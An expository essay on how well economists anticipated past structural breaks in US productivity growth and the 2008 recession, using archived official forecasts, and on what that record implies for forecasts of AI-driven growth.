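# How well macroeconomic forecasters have anticipated structural breaks in growth

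## What a structural break in growth is, and what counts as anticipating one

A structural break in growth is a lasting change in the average rate at which an economy grows, rather than a temporary recession or boom. The United States has had at least two since the Second World War. Productivity growth fell by about half in the early 1970s and recovered in the mid-1990s. Such breaks matter for long-term planning because a small difference in growth compounds into a large difference in incomes, tax revenue and the cost of pensions. Some researchers now expect artificial intelligence to raise growth by far more than either of those breaks changed it, while the typical economist's forecast includes no such increase. How far to trust that forecast depends partly on how well economists anticipated past breaks.

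### Trend, level and cycle

Output equals hours worked times labor productivity, which is output per hour (Cashell, 2008, *Productivity Growth*, a briefing for the US Congress). In the long run, hours follow the size of the population, so lasting gains in living standards have to come from labor productivity.

Labor productivity can rise because workers have more machines and buildings to work with. It can also rise because they get more out of the same equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures the second kind of gain, as the part of output growth that measured growth in labor and capital does not account for. The usual bookkeeping is

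growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labor + growth of TFP,

where α is the capital share, the part of national income that does not go to labor. Take an economy with a capital share of one third, in which output and capital both grow by 3% a year and hours by 1%. Capital then contributes 1 percentage point of growth and labor two thirds of a point, which leaves TFP growth of about 1.3%. Labor productivity meanwhile grows by 2%. Most of what follows concerns labor productivity, for a practical reason that Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, give for their own choice: few records survive of what economists at the time believed about long-run TFP growth.

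Trend growth is the rate that remains after averaging out short-lived ups and downs. As a working rule, Cashell counts a growth rate as a trend only if it persists for more than one business cycle, because productivity also moves with the cycle. When a recession begins, firms are slow to lay off workers they would later have to rehire, so output falls faster than hours. When demand returns, those workers become busier and output per hour jumps. US labor productivity fell at an annual rate of 1.0% in the contraction of 1990–91 and rose at 2.1% a year in the ten-year expansion that followed, so a forecaster who missed that recession was not necessarily wrong about trend growth.

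A one-off change in the level of output is harder to tell from a break in growth than a recession is. Suppose the logarithm of output per hour follows a straight line over time, *a* + *gt*. In a recession the economy drops below the line and later returns to it. A change in level alters *a*, so the line jumps and then continues at its old slope. A break in growth alters the slope, *g*. Perron's *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989) made this distinction standard in the statistics of long time series by treating the crash of 1929 as a change in level and the slowdown after 1973 as a change in slope. In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, Zivot and Andrews objected that he had treated the dates of those two breaks as known in advance. Later tests, reviewed in Hansen's *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (2001), estimate the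 date of a break from the data.

A slow change in the level of output looks just like faster growth while it is under way. Acemoglu (2024), who doubts the more optimistic forecasts for AI, mentions a Goldman Sachs prediction that generative AI will raise world output by 7% over a decade, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. If the gain stops there, growth returns to its old rate in year eleven and the episode was a change in level, but a statistician could not know that in year six.

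### The size of the known breaks, and of the one in question

Edge and colleagues estimate that labor productivity in the United States grew by about 3% a year through the mid-1960s, about 1.5% in the 1970s, and nearly 3% again in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Cashell, who uses longer periods, reports 2.8% for 1947–73, 1.4% for 1973–95 and 2.5% for 1995–2007. Output per hour doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in about 47 years at 1.5%, which is a large difference for anyone designing a pension system.

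These breaks were hard to see in the yearly figures. Edge and colleagues report that the standard deviation of annual productivity growth, its typical distance from its average, is about as large as the breaks. If variation of that size follows a bell curve, growth will be at least 1.5 percentage points below trend in about one year in six, even when the trend hasn't changed.

The acceleration that some people expect from AI would be far larger than these shifts. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, uses "Singularity" to mean a sharp, self-reinforcing rise in growth driven by information technology. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) dates its arrival to the year in which economic growth passes 20%, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years. His figure refers to total output and the American ones to output per hour, but growth in hours is far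 too small to explain the difference. A rise from 2.5% to 20% would be more than eleven times as large as the change after 1973.

His mechanism depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input with another when relative costs change. If the elasticity between information capital (such as computers and software) and labor is below one, cheaper computing eventually matters less and less because labor becomes the bottleneck. If it is above one, information capital takes a growing share of income as it gets cheaper. Growth then feeds on itself, because the economy can produce more computers but cannot add workers at will.

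A sudden jump in growth to 20% would stand out from the noise within a year. But if growth rose gradually, it would first pass through 3%, 4% and 5%, where it would resemble growth in the late 1990s, when economists took years to agree that anything had changed.

### Three standards for a forecaster

Economists can "miss" a break in several senses, and a forecaster can fail in one sense without failing in the others.

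The most demanding standard is to predict the break beforehand. A forecaster in 1970 would have met it by publishing a forecast of lower trend growth from the middle of the decade on. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, set six conditions for doing this. The break must be predictable, and predictable from relevant information that the forecaster already has. A model of suitable form must also exist, and the forecaster must be able to select and estimate it before the break occurs. They distinguish information about "normal forces" from information about "break drivers". This distinction explains much of the difficulty, because whatever moves growth around its average from year to year need not be connected to whatever changes the average. They conclude that failure "remains likely" and add methods for modeling a break while it is in progress.

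Those methods serve a lower standard, recognizing the break soon after it has begun. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, propose watching for successive forecast errors that have the same sign and keep growing. If trend growth in output per hour falls by 1.5 percentage points and a forecaster keeps extrapolating the old trend, actual output per hour will be 1.5% below the forecast after one year, about 3% below after two and about 4.5% after three. Ordinary noise obscures this pattern, so even a forecaster who is looking for it needs time to recognize the break. How much delay is tolerable depends on how the forecast is used, and two years of error are less of a problem for a ten-year budget than for a central bank.

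A forecaster may also anticipate a break without predicting that it will happen, by giving it a realistic probability beforehand. Someone whose central forecast is 2% growth can consistently believe there is a one-in-ten chance of a very different decade. Most published forecasts give only a central figure, so readers can't see any such belief. These probabilities are also hard to evaluate. A one-in-ten estimate may have been right even if the event doesn't happen, so the only real check is to collect many such estimates and see whether the events occurred about one time in ten. Two breaks in fifty years of American data are too few for that, so the evidence has to come from other countries as well.

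These judgments must rest on the data the forecaster had at the time. Economists call an estimate made using only the data then available a real-time estimate, and a dated edition of a forecast or data series a vintage. Statistical agencies revise output and hours for years after first publishing them. Edge and colleagues found the revisions of the late 1990s especially pronounced, and concluded that understanding how forecasts evolved in those years requires the original vintages. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* reports a similar problem in Canada, where conclusions about whether trend growth had declined since 1990 varied considerably from year to year, partly because of revisions and partly because each new year of data changed how earlier years were interpreted.

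That second source of instability would remain even if the agencies never revised a number. The 1996 value of a trend line on a modern chart depends on figures for 1997 and later, which nobody had in 1996. Almost any forecaster of the time looks slow to spot a change in trend when measured against such a line.

### Two inferences about AI

Forecasters' record bears on two arguments that people draw from economics against an imminent transformation by AI. The first is that an AI-driven acceleration is unlikely because economists do not forecast one. The second is that an acceleration is not near because the data show no sign of one.

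The premise of the argument from forecasts is sound. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a strong track record and the general public. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual official and private baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. When asked to assume rapid AI progress, the experts raised their growth forecast to about 4%. Karger and colleagues do not claim that these numbers rule anything out.

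Writers who argue for the conclusion usually offer further support. In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023), the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI engineer Zhengdong Wang start from the fact that trend growth of income per head in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with steam, electricity and computers. They say that only strong evidence should lead anyone to expect something hugely different. They add that financial markets support this view, because investors who expected great wealth or great danger soon would push real interest rates up, and rates were low when they wrote. Acemoglu holds that neither economic theory nor the data support the exuberant forecasts. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that he expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, and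 contrasts his figure with others' projections of world growth above 30% a year.

The argument from data comes from Nordhaus, who applied six tests to US figures and wrote that they "suggest that the Singularity is not near". Extrapolating from the two tests that came out positive put it a century or more away. The final version of his paper appeared in 2021. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarized the result as "not before 2100" and asked whether it was a good test of predictions about when advanced AI will arrive. In *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now follows twelve indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's list. On July 1, 2026, the lab reported "no decisive evidence of transformation at present" and gave no date for when a transformation might occur.

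The opposing prediction comes from Karnofsky (2016), who wrote *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution, and put the probability of it within twenty years at 10% or more. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* restates this as a chance of at least 10% by 2036. Karnofsky wrote that without this estimate, the organization would not have given the risks of AI as high a priority as it planned to.

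His claim is probabilistic, so a median forecast of 2.5% growth does not contradict it. He also does not claim that growth will pass 20% by 2036. AI that could do the work in most full-time jobs at a cost similar to employing people would already meet his more detailed definition, and the effect on output could come later. Still, for an economic transformation to be well under way by the mid-2030s, growth would probably have to start rising around the end of the 2020s, many decades earlier than in Nordhaus's extrapolations.

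### What an absence of warning is worth

Both arguments rely on an absence, one of a forecast and the other of a signal in the data. How much evidence such an absence provides depends on statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real effect.

Suppose Anna may drive over to see her brother tonight, and that if she comes she will arrive at about six. At half past six he looks at the driveway and finds it empty. If she is coming, he had a 90% chance of seeing a car there by now, so the power of his test is 90%. A neighbor's similar car is parked there one evening in twenty, so he had a 5% chance of seeing a car even if she stayed home. The probability of an empty driveway is therefore 10% if she is coming and 95% if she is not. Dividing 10% by 95% gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.105, and by Bayes' rule he should multiply his earlier odds by it. If he had thought she was as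 likely to come as not, he should now put the probability of her coming at a little under 10%.

If he had looked at three o'clock, he would also have found the driveway empty. But it would be empty at three 95% of the time whether or not she was coming at six, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his odds stay even.

Whether Nordhaus could find signs of a coming break in the data depends on how close the economy was to one when he looked. In his growth model, the capital share rises gradually for decades before output takes off, so forecasters would have plenty of warning if the economy followed that path. They might have hardly any if a new technology caused a sudden acceleration.

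The strength of a forecast of no acceleration as evidence depends on how often economists make that forecast when an acceleration is coming, compared with how often they make it when none is. If, to use invented numbers, they would forecast no acceleration in 90% of the cases where one was coming and 98% of the cases where none was, the likelihood ratio is about 0.92, and the forecast lowers a prior probability of 10% to 9.3%. If economists usually see breaks coming, the same forecast would be strong evidence against one. The historical record can help settle which of these is nearer the truth. It has much less bearing on the reasons economists give, such as Ramani and Wang's point that a few tasks that are hard to automate can hold back a whole economy. Those reasons have to be judged separately, and a poor forecasting record does not make an acceleration likely.

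## Archived forecasts of US productivity in the 1970s and 1990s

Edge and colleagues collected archived long-run forecasts of US productivity, from official bodies and one survey, published around the slowdown of the early 1970s and the acceleration of the mid-1990s. None of the forecasts predicted either break, and most took about five years to adjust to it.

### The slowdown of the 1970s

The only near-continuous series of estimates for the 1970s comes from the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president and writes the *Economic Report of the President* each January or February. In early 1970 the Council put trend growth in output per hour for the whole economy at 2.8% a year, having just raised it from 2.5%. It kept the 2.8% estimate in 1971, gave no figure in its 1972 and 1973 reports, and lowered the estimate to 2.4% in early 1974. It again gave no figure in 1975 and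 1976, then cut the estimate to 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979.

Cashell dates the slowdown to 1973. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, dates it to 1974 in a review of its own record (CBO 2023). The Council had made just under a third of its eventual revision by the beginning of 1974, a little over half by early 1977 and all of it by early 1979, about five years after the break on either date.

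The cut in early 1974 may not have been a response to that break, because output per hour did not fall sharply until later in the year. Productivity had also been weak in the late 1960s. Kendrick, a productivity specialist at George Washington University, dated the slowdown from 1966, which would mean the Council took about thirteen years to recognize it. Later data do not support the earlier date. In Cashell's figures, output per hour grew by 2.9% a year between the business-cycle peaks of 1969 and 1973, slightly faster than in the previous cycle.

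Perry (1977), in *Potential Output and Productivity*, reported that output per hour in nonfarm business fell by 3.5% in 1974, the first sizable decline since the war. In 1976, after a strong recovery, it was only 2.25% above its 1973 level, whereas growth at the earlier rate of 2.8% a year would have put it 8.6% above.

Economists disagreed about how to interpret this because a severe recession had come in between. The Council blamed slow capital accumulation and the jump in energy prices, and expected potential output to grow by 3.5% a year through 1980. Data Resources, a private forecasting firm, expected 3.35%. Perry returned to a method of estimating potential output that he called "previously successful", and Edge and colleagues describe him as still very optimistic about trend productivity that year. The method's earlier success was on data from before the break, so it didn't guarantee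 that the method would work afterward.

Women and teenagers were taking jobs in surprising numbers, and Perry devoted much of his analysis to them. Their extra hours raised total output, which partly hid the weakness in productivity. According to Edge and colleagues, it was the late 1970s before academic economists began to agree that productivity had slowed.

### The acceleration of the 1990s

The record is fuller for the 1990s. Besides the Council's figures, it includes CBO's annual projections and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists have predicted productivity growth over the next ten years each February since 1992. The table lists the forecasts Edge and colleagues collected, in percent a year, by year of publication.

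| Year | CBO | Council of Economic Advisers | Survey of Professional Forecasters (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The changes in the forecasts are more informative than their levels, because CBO's figures are averages over eleven years, the Council's are averages over six to nine, and the survey did not specify which measure of productivity it meant.

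Two of the three forecasts were lower in early 1997 than in early 1995, and the third was unchanged. CBO was the first to raise its forecast, which reached 1.8% in 1999. The Council and the survey were then still within 0.1 percentage point of their starting values, and they did not catch up until early 2000. If the acceleration began in 1995, as Cashell says, CBO was about halfway to its later figure of 2.2% after four years, and all three forecasts had essentially adjusted after five. CBO now dates the acceleration from 1997, which shortens the delay to about three years.

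Between 1969 and 1997, the Council's forecast of productivity growth was highest in 1970 and 1971, at 2.8%, shortly before growth slowed, and lowest from 1995 to 1997, at 1.2%, when growth was picking up. The early figures cover the whole economy and the later ones only nonfarm business, but the pattern is what one would expect from forecasters who revise toward recent experience and so are most committed to a trend when it has lasted longest. Edge and colleagues can reproduce most of the movements in these forecasts with a simple updating rule.

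The data available in early 1997 gave economists little reason to change their minds. Those data showed nonfarm output per hour growing by 0.2% in 1993, 0.5% in 1994, 0.2% in 1995 and 0.7% in 1996. By early 2004 the agencies had revised those figures to 0.5%, 1.3%, 0.6% and 2.5%. In the revised data, 1996 is the first strong year of the acceleration, but in early 1997 it looked like another weak year.

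Part of the jump in the forecasts of early 2000 came from a change of definition. In late 1999 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, began to count spending on software as investment and so as part of output. Together with other changes of method, this added 0.4 percentage point a year to measured output growth in 1987–94 and 0.2 point in 1995–98. Because the revision raised measured growth more before the break than after it, it cannot have created the acceleration, but it did make the forecasters' change of mind look bigger than it was. Survey panelists estimated, on average, that the revision had changed their long-run forecasts by about 0.2 point, which leaves roughly 0.5 point of the survey's 0.7-point increase to other causes.

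In 1997 Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist who had recently been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, put trend productivity growth at 1.1%, its average over the preceding 23 years. His article, now online as The American Prospect's *Speed Limit* (2001), separates two claims that people often confused: that tight monetary policy was holding output below what the economy could already produce, and that the trend itself was, or could be, much faster than the conventional estimate of 2 to 2.5% a year for total output. Blinder argued against betting heavily on faster growth. His 23-year window began just after the previous break, so it gave him a good average for the slow period, and 1.1% was slightly above the growth shown for the most recent years in the data available in early 1997. But two or three years of faster growth would barely change an average that long.

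Productivity figures improved during 1997, but it was still unclear whether trend growth had risen. In early 1998 The New York Review of Books noted that productivity had grown by nearly 2% a year since 1996, compared with a trend of 1% since the early 1970s, but that growth had probably slowed significantly in the latest quarter.

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University estimated the trend at 1.85% in 1999. He raised this to 2.25% in 2000, partly because of the new definitions, and to 2.5% in 2003. In *Was the Economy of the 1990s a New One?*, presented at a briefing for the Senate Budget Committee, Gordon (2000) said that growth had exceeded any rate economists believed feasible as recently as 1997. Cashell reports that Gordon thought the electric motor, the internal combustion engine and the telephone had done far more for the economy than the computer, and that technological progress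 was running into diminishing returns. Gordon nevertheless raised his estimate by about a third in four years because measured growth had risen.

### Why the forecasters missed both shifts

According to CBO, productivity growth fluctuates widely from quarter to quarter, but its average tends to be stable for long periods, so the past average is usually a good basis for a forecast. Most forecasters in the 1970s assumed that the trend of the previous decades would continue, and they overestimated growth. In the late 1990s, forecasters underestimated the new trend for several years. To do better, they would have had to foresee changes in investment, education or technology, which CBO considers hard to forecast and easy to identify only several years later.

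Cashell, writing 35 years after the productivity slowdown of the 1970s, still calls it poorly understood. Economists first suspected the oil price increase of 1973. But oil prices doubled again between 1979 and 1981 and fell by nearly half in 1986, and the productivity trend did not shift either time. In 1987 the economic historian Angus Maddison examined fourteen possible causes. Together they accounted for 41% of the slowdown in output growth, and the largest accounted for less than a seventh of it. If economists could not explain most of the slowdown fourteen years after it began, they could hardly have predicted it from its causes.

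The forecasters also all missed the acceleration, and by similar amounts. Cashell compares forecasts of total output growth by CBO, the White House budget office and the Blue Chip survey, an average of about fifty private forecasts. All three were too low in every year from 1996 to 2000, by about 1.6 percentage points on average, and they never differed from one another by more than 0.3 point. CBO (2002), an earlier review of the agency's record, explains the similarity. Forecasters all work from the same basic information, and CBO looks at other people's forecasts when it makes its own, which may influence theirs in turn. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

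The same review calls 1995–2000 a "mirror image" of the late 1970s. Five-year forecasts of output growth from the late 1970s were about 2 percentage points a year too high, and those made between 1992 and 1996 were more than 1 point too low. Misjudging the trend caused only part of these errors. The Council's estimate of trend productivity growth fell by 1.3 points over the whole of the 1970s, and the back-to-back recessions of the early 1980s probably account for much of the remaining error.

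### Who expected the acceleration

Some economists had long expected computers to raise productivity. Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, wrote in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains came around the mid-1990s, so anyone who had forecast them for the mid-1980s was about ten years early.

The economic historian Paul David offered a reason for the delay in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Electric motors supplied only about a twentieth of the power in American factories around 1900 and passed half only around 1920. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and workflow around the motors. Manufacturing productivity then surged in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations. David used the comparison to argue for patience with computers, but did not predict when productivity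 growth would rise or by how much. The comparison could not have supplied a date, because forty years after the first commercial computers is the early 1990s, while forty years after the first microprocessor is 2011.

Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, and Lorin Hitt studied more than 300 large American firms over 1987–91 and found high returns on computer spending. In a 1996 paper, they concluded that Solow's paradox had disappeared, at least in their sample. Their findings were good evidence that computers were already making some firms more productive while the national figures were still weak. The study was not a forecast of national growth, which also depended on how much firms would later invest and on everything else that affects productivity.

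Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, came closest to recognizing the acceleration as it happened. In September 1996 he argued against raising interest rates because he thought the productivity statistics were probably wrong. Profits and pay were rising while prices stayed under control, which was hard to explain unless firms were getting more output from each hour of work. Federal Reserve staff had also found that the official figures implied long declines in productivity in many service industries, which he thought implausible.

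Greenspan was right about 1996, as the later revision from 0.7% to 2.5% confirmed. His argument from profits and prices was stronger than his argument that the statistics understated productivity in services. If they had done so for decades, the error predated the acceleration and would not by itself show that the trend had changed. He also did not estimate the size of the acceleration. In July 1997 he told Congress that nobody could know whether the country was seeing a change that comes once or twice in a century or an unusual stretch of an ordinary expansion. He had not predicted the break, but he recognized that one was possible about a year after it began, some three years before most forecasters did.

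Critics of the official forecasts argued in The American Prospect that labor supply and productivity growth both respond to demand, so the Federal Reserve, the White House and CBO might be "inadvertently setting growth rates" when they believed they were forecasting them. If the central bank thinks the economy can't grow faster than 2.5%, it will raise interest rates whenever growth exceeds that rate, and the slow growth that follows will seem to confirm its estimate. A letter to Blinder in The American Prospect (2001) also reported "many signs of a higher potential growth rate". The fall in unemployment to 3.9% by April 2000, while the Federal Reserve largely let the boom continue, partly supports the critics. But CBO attributes the acceleration to faster technological progress, especially in information technology, and to heavy investment in the new equipment, neither of which requires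 the critics' theory to be true.

Historical precedent supported the skeptics. *No Productivity Boom for Workers*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, objected that a jump in productivity growth from 1% to 3 or 4% would exceed anything in the historical record. Ramani and Wang use past growth rates to make a similar argument about AI. According to CBO's current figures, growth rose from 1.5% to somewhat more than 3%. The rise was smaller than the one the article rejected, but it still doubled the growth rate.

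### Errors in the other direction

Once forecasters had accepted that productivity growth had accelerated, they extrapolated the faster rate. CBO's long-run forecast of productivity growth peaked at 2.7% in early 2001, when the latest data showed growth of 4.4% in 2000. Statistical agencies later cut the 2000 figure to 2.8%, and CBO lowered its forecast to 2.2% within a year. Even the lower forecast assumed that the faster trend would last for a decade, but it ended around the middle of that decade.

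The Council had made a milder error of this kind in the 1980s. From 1983 to 1991 it forecast nonfarm business productivity growth of 1.8 to 2.1% a year. Actual growth between the business-cycle peaks of 1981 and 1990 was 1.6% a year. The Council then stopped expecting a recovery and cut its forecast to 1.4% in 1992 and 1.2% in 1995, just as growth began to pick up.

A much older and more famous forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. In December 1938 Alvin Hansen of Harvard, then president of the American Economic Association, told its members that the United States faced lasting stagnation. He argued that investment had depended on new inventions, new territory and a growing population. The frontier had closed and population growth had roughly halved, so invention alone would have to generate enough investment to keep people employed. He expected weak recoveries and persistent unemployment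 unless the government made up the shortfall in investment.

The population grew by about 9 million in the 1930s, 19 million in the 1940s and 28 million in the 1950s. Output per hour grew faster from 1947 to 1973 than in either of the two periods that followed. Hansen's forecast is partly defensible because it was about demand and employment more than productivity, and because he made it conditional on government policy, which the war and the much larger budgets after it transformed. But he was wrong about population. He reasoned from the causes of growth, which CBO says is difficult, and his account of those causes may even have been correct. He still went wrong because he assumed that one of them would stay as it had been in the previous decade.

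### How much two breaks can establish

Archives like these show how long forecasters took to respond and in which direction they erred, but not how often forecasters foresee breaks. Suppose they foresee each break with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that they miss two out of two is then (1 − *p*)², which is 25% if *p* is 50% and falls below 5% only if *p* is above about 78%. Two misses are therefore evidence against the idea that economists nearly always see breaks coming, but are too few to tell whether they never do or do so half the time.

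Studying more forecasters over the same two breaks adds little evidence, because forecasters tend to make similar errors at the same time. CBO warned in 2002 that its 24 two-year forecasts were too few to reliably indicate the direction or size of future errors. It has made more forecasts since then, but its latest review, CBO (2025), goes back only to 1976, after the first break.

The people who called these shifts early are even harder to evaluate. Greenspan's call is remembered because productivity growth did accelerate. A fair test would also have to include everyone who announced a lasting productivity boom or slump that never came, and no archive collects those announcements.

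## Archived forecasts of the 2008 crisis and the slow growth after it

Output collapsed suddenly in the American recession of December 2007 to June 2009. Several institutions that missed the recession later released their internal forecasts and reviewed their mistakes. Growth in the United States and Britain stayed slow for years after the recession, and forecasters took far longer to accept the slow growth than to recognize the collapse.

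### Successive forecasts for 2008 and 2009

In October 2007, two months after the first serious turmoil in credit markets, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York forecast that the US economy would grow by 2.6% in 2008. *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011), the bank's review of its own record, reported that the economy shrank by 3.3%, an error of 5.9 percentage points. Statisticians later revised the estimated decline to 2.8%, which lowers the error to 5.4 points.

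The table shows the forecasts over the next year. The Federal Reserve Board's staff prepare projections for the Fed's policymakers, who also make their own. The staff figures and the outcomes come from the Federal Reserve's *Forecasts of Economic Activity in the Great Recession, Accessible Data* (2015), the policymakers' ranges from the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2008), and the August figure from the New York Fed's *Blackbook* (2008), a confidential briefing. Growth is the percent change from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next. Errors are forecast minus outcome, in percentage points.

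| Date of forecast | Forecaster | 2008 | Error | 2009 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | New York Fed staff | 2.6 | 5.4 | – | – |
| June 2008 | Board staff | 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| June 2008 | Policymakers | 1.0 to 1.6 | 3.8 to 4.4 | 2.0 to 2.8 | 2.2 to 3.0 |
| August 2008 | New York Fed staff | – | – | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| October 2008 | Policymakers | 0.0 to 0.3 | 2.8 to 3.1 | −0.2 to 1.1 | 0.0 to 1.3 |
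| Outcome | | −2.8 | | −0.2 | |

By August 2008 the New York Fed's economists thought a recession had quite possibly begun, yet they lowered their growth forecast for 2009 only from 3.0% to 2.5%. On September 12, three days before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, they still expected the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate from 2% to 3% by the end of 2009, assuming that the risk of a severe recession had fallen. The Federal Reserve cut the rate almost to zero in December 2008.

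Part of the error on growth comes from data revisions. In a reply to readers, Potter pointed out that the first official figures showed only a mild fall in output for 2008. Against those figures, the October 2007 forecast missed by nearer 3 percentage points than 6, and the policymakers' October 2008 forecast looks quite good.

Unemployment is a fairer test because statisticians hardly revise it. In June 2008 the policymakers expected a rate of 5.3 to 5.8% at the end of 2009, and in October they expected 7.1 to 7.6%. In mid-December the Federal Reserve's forecasts showed a peak of 8.2%, according to Equitable Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic*. The rate reached about 10%. The forecasts were therefore too low by around 4.5 points in June, 2.5 points in October and a little under 2 points in December, three months after Lehman's failure.

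Private forecasters did no better. Potter reports that his colleagues' forecasts stayed close to the Blue Chip average. *There will be growth in the spring* (Ahir and Loungani 2014) found that the average private forecast had predicted none of the 62 national recessions of 2008–09 by September of the year before. CBO lists turning points in the business cycle among the main causes of its large errors since 1976.

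The International Monetary Fund (IMF) raised its growth outlook in July 2007 but became more cautious that October. In November, according to HOFINET's *Global Financial Crisis*, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke gave Congress a "ballpark estimate" of $150 billion for losses on subprime mortgages. In April 2008 the IMF estimated that financial institutions might lose as much as $1 trillion, which some senior officials in rich countries called alarmist. By that summer the IMF's managers were reassuring again and said that the United States had avoided a hard landing. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) concludes that the IMF did not foresee the crisis, its timing or its size.

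### The probability of a disaster

The Federal Reserve's economists also underestimated the probability of the crisis. AIER, an American research institute, examined a Board staff forecast from October 2007 and found that its 90% band for growth barely reached zero. If the remaining 10% is split evenly above and below the band, the staff put the chance of negative growth at about one in twenty. Growth was below the band for most of 2008 and 2009.

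The New York economists considered the risks greater than private forecasters did, but they too underestimated them. According to Potter, they did not put the probability of a recession as deep as the actual one above 15% until November 2008.

Potter explains that economists usually judged such probabilities from past forecast errors. Between 1986 and 2006, autumn forecasts came within 1.3 percentage points of the next year's growth 70% of the time. If errors followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 1.25 points, and an error of 5.9 points would be nearly five standard deviations, which should happen about once in a million forecasts. Those twenty years were much more likely an unusually quiet sample, and economists call the period the Great Moderation. In *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, Ng and Tambalotti (2012) tried to measure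 how far the calm years had made the recession look nearly impossible.

Robert Barro of Harvard, an adviser to the New York Fed, suggested looking at evidence from other countries. Share prices in the United States had fallen about as far as in countries that went on to suffer depressions. Including this raised the probability of a recession as deep as the actual one to about 50%. But nobody could have made this calculation in October 2007, because it depended on a stock market collapse that had not yet happened.

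### How well the explanations fit the dates

The reviews blame economic models, the long calm and assumptions that forecasters shared. Each explanation fits some of the dates better than others.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office points out that the standard models of the time represented money and asset markets only crudely. They left out a loop in which falling asset prices weaken banks, banks lend less, and spending and asset prices fall further. This omission explains the forecasts made between August 2007 and September 2008 well. Potter says his colleagues understood the risk of a financial crisis from mid-2007, but could not fully connect it to output and jobs until 2008.

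A better model of banks would not have corrected earlier misjudgments of house prices. In 2004 and 2005 New York Fed economists studied these prices and found no convincing evidence that they were too high. A warning also did not require a sophisticated model. From 2001 the IMF regularly checked emerging economies for signs of weakness, and using data from September 2007, it rated as vulnerable every one that later needed a rescue program. In 2003–04 some senior staff proposed adding rich countries to the exercise, but the IMF did not do so until 2009. When staff then applied the new version to data available in 2006, it put the United States, Britain and Iceland at high risk of a financial crisis in 2007.

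Those results are less impressive than they sound. The designers of the 2009 version knew which countries had just had a crisis. The score for the emerging economies counts hits but not false alarms, so an exercise that rated most countries as vulnerable would have had the same hits.

Potter says forecasters' biggest failure was complacency after decades of calm. They had measured their uncertainty on data from a quiet period, much as Blinder had measured trend productivity on the 23 years after the previous break. This explains why the uncertainty bands around forecasts from 2007 and early 2008 were so narrow. It explains much less about the forecasts of October 2008, when policymakers underestimated unemployment by about 2.5 percentage points even though nobody could still have thought the economy was calm.

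The Evaluation Office also found a "high degree of groupthink" at the IMF. Staff accepted the American and British authorities' view that their countries' banks were sound, partly because those authorities had better access to the banks' data. Some staff disagreed, but several senior staff members told the evaluators that strong contrarian views could ruin a career. In the spring of 2005, one member of the IMF's board had called the situation "the calm before the storm". The published forecasts therefore did not reflect some of the doubt within the Fund.

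The evaluators considered lack of data a minor problem. The IMF produced its trillion-dollar estimate of April 2008 from information it already had. In an interview with the Yale Program on Financial Stability (2022), Potter said that before the crisis the New York Fed's researchers had not worked with its bank supervisors as productively as they could have. At both institutions, some people knew a good deal about the banks, but other people wrote the growth forecast.

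### Who gave warning

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office lists analysts who foresaw trouble by 2006. Robert Shiller of Yale argued in 2005 that speculation was driving house prices. Paul Krugman predicted in 2006 that falling asset prices would cause a recession. That year, Nouriel Roubini of New York University asked which institutions held the mortgage risk and what would happen to them when house prices fell. Potter concedes that analysts such as Roubini judged the danger significantly better than his own colleagues did.

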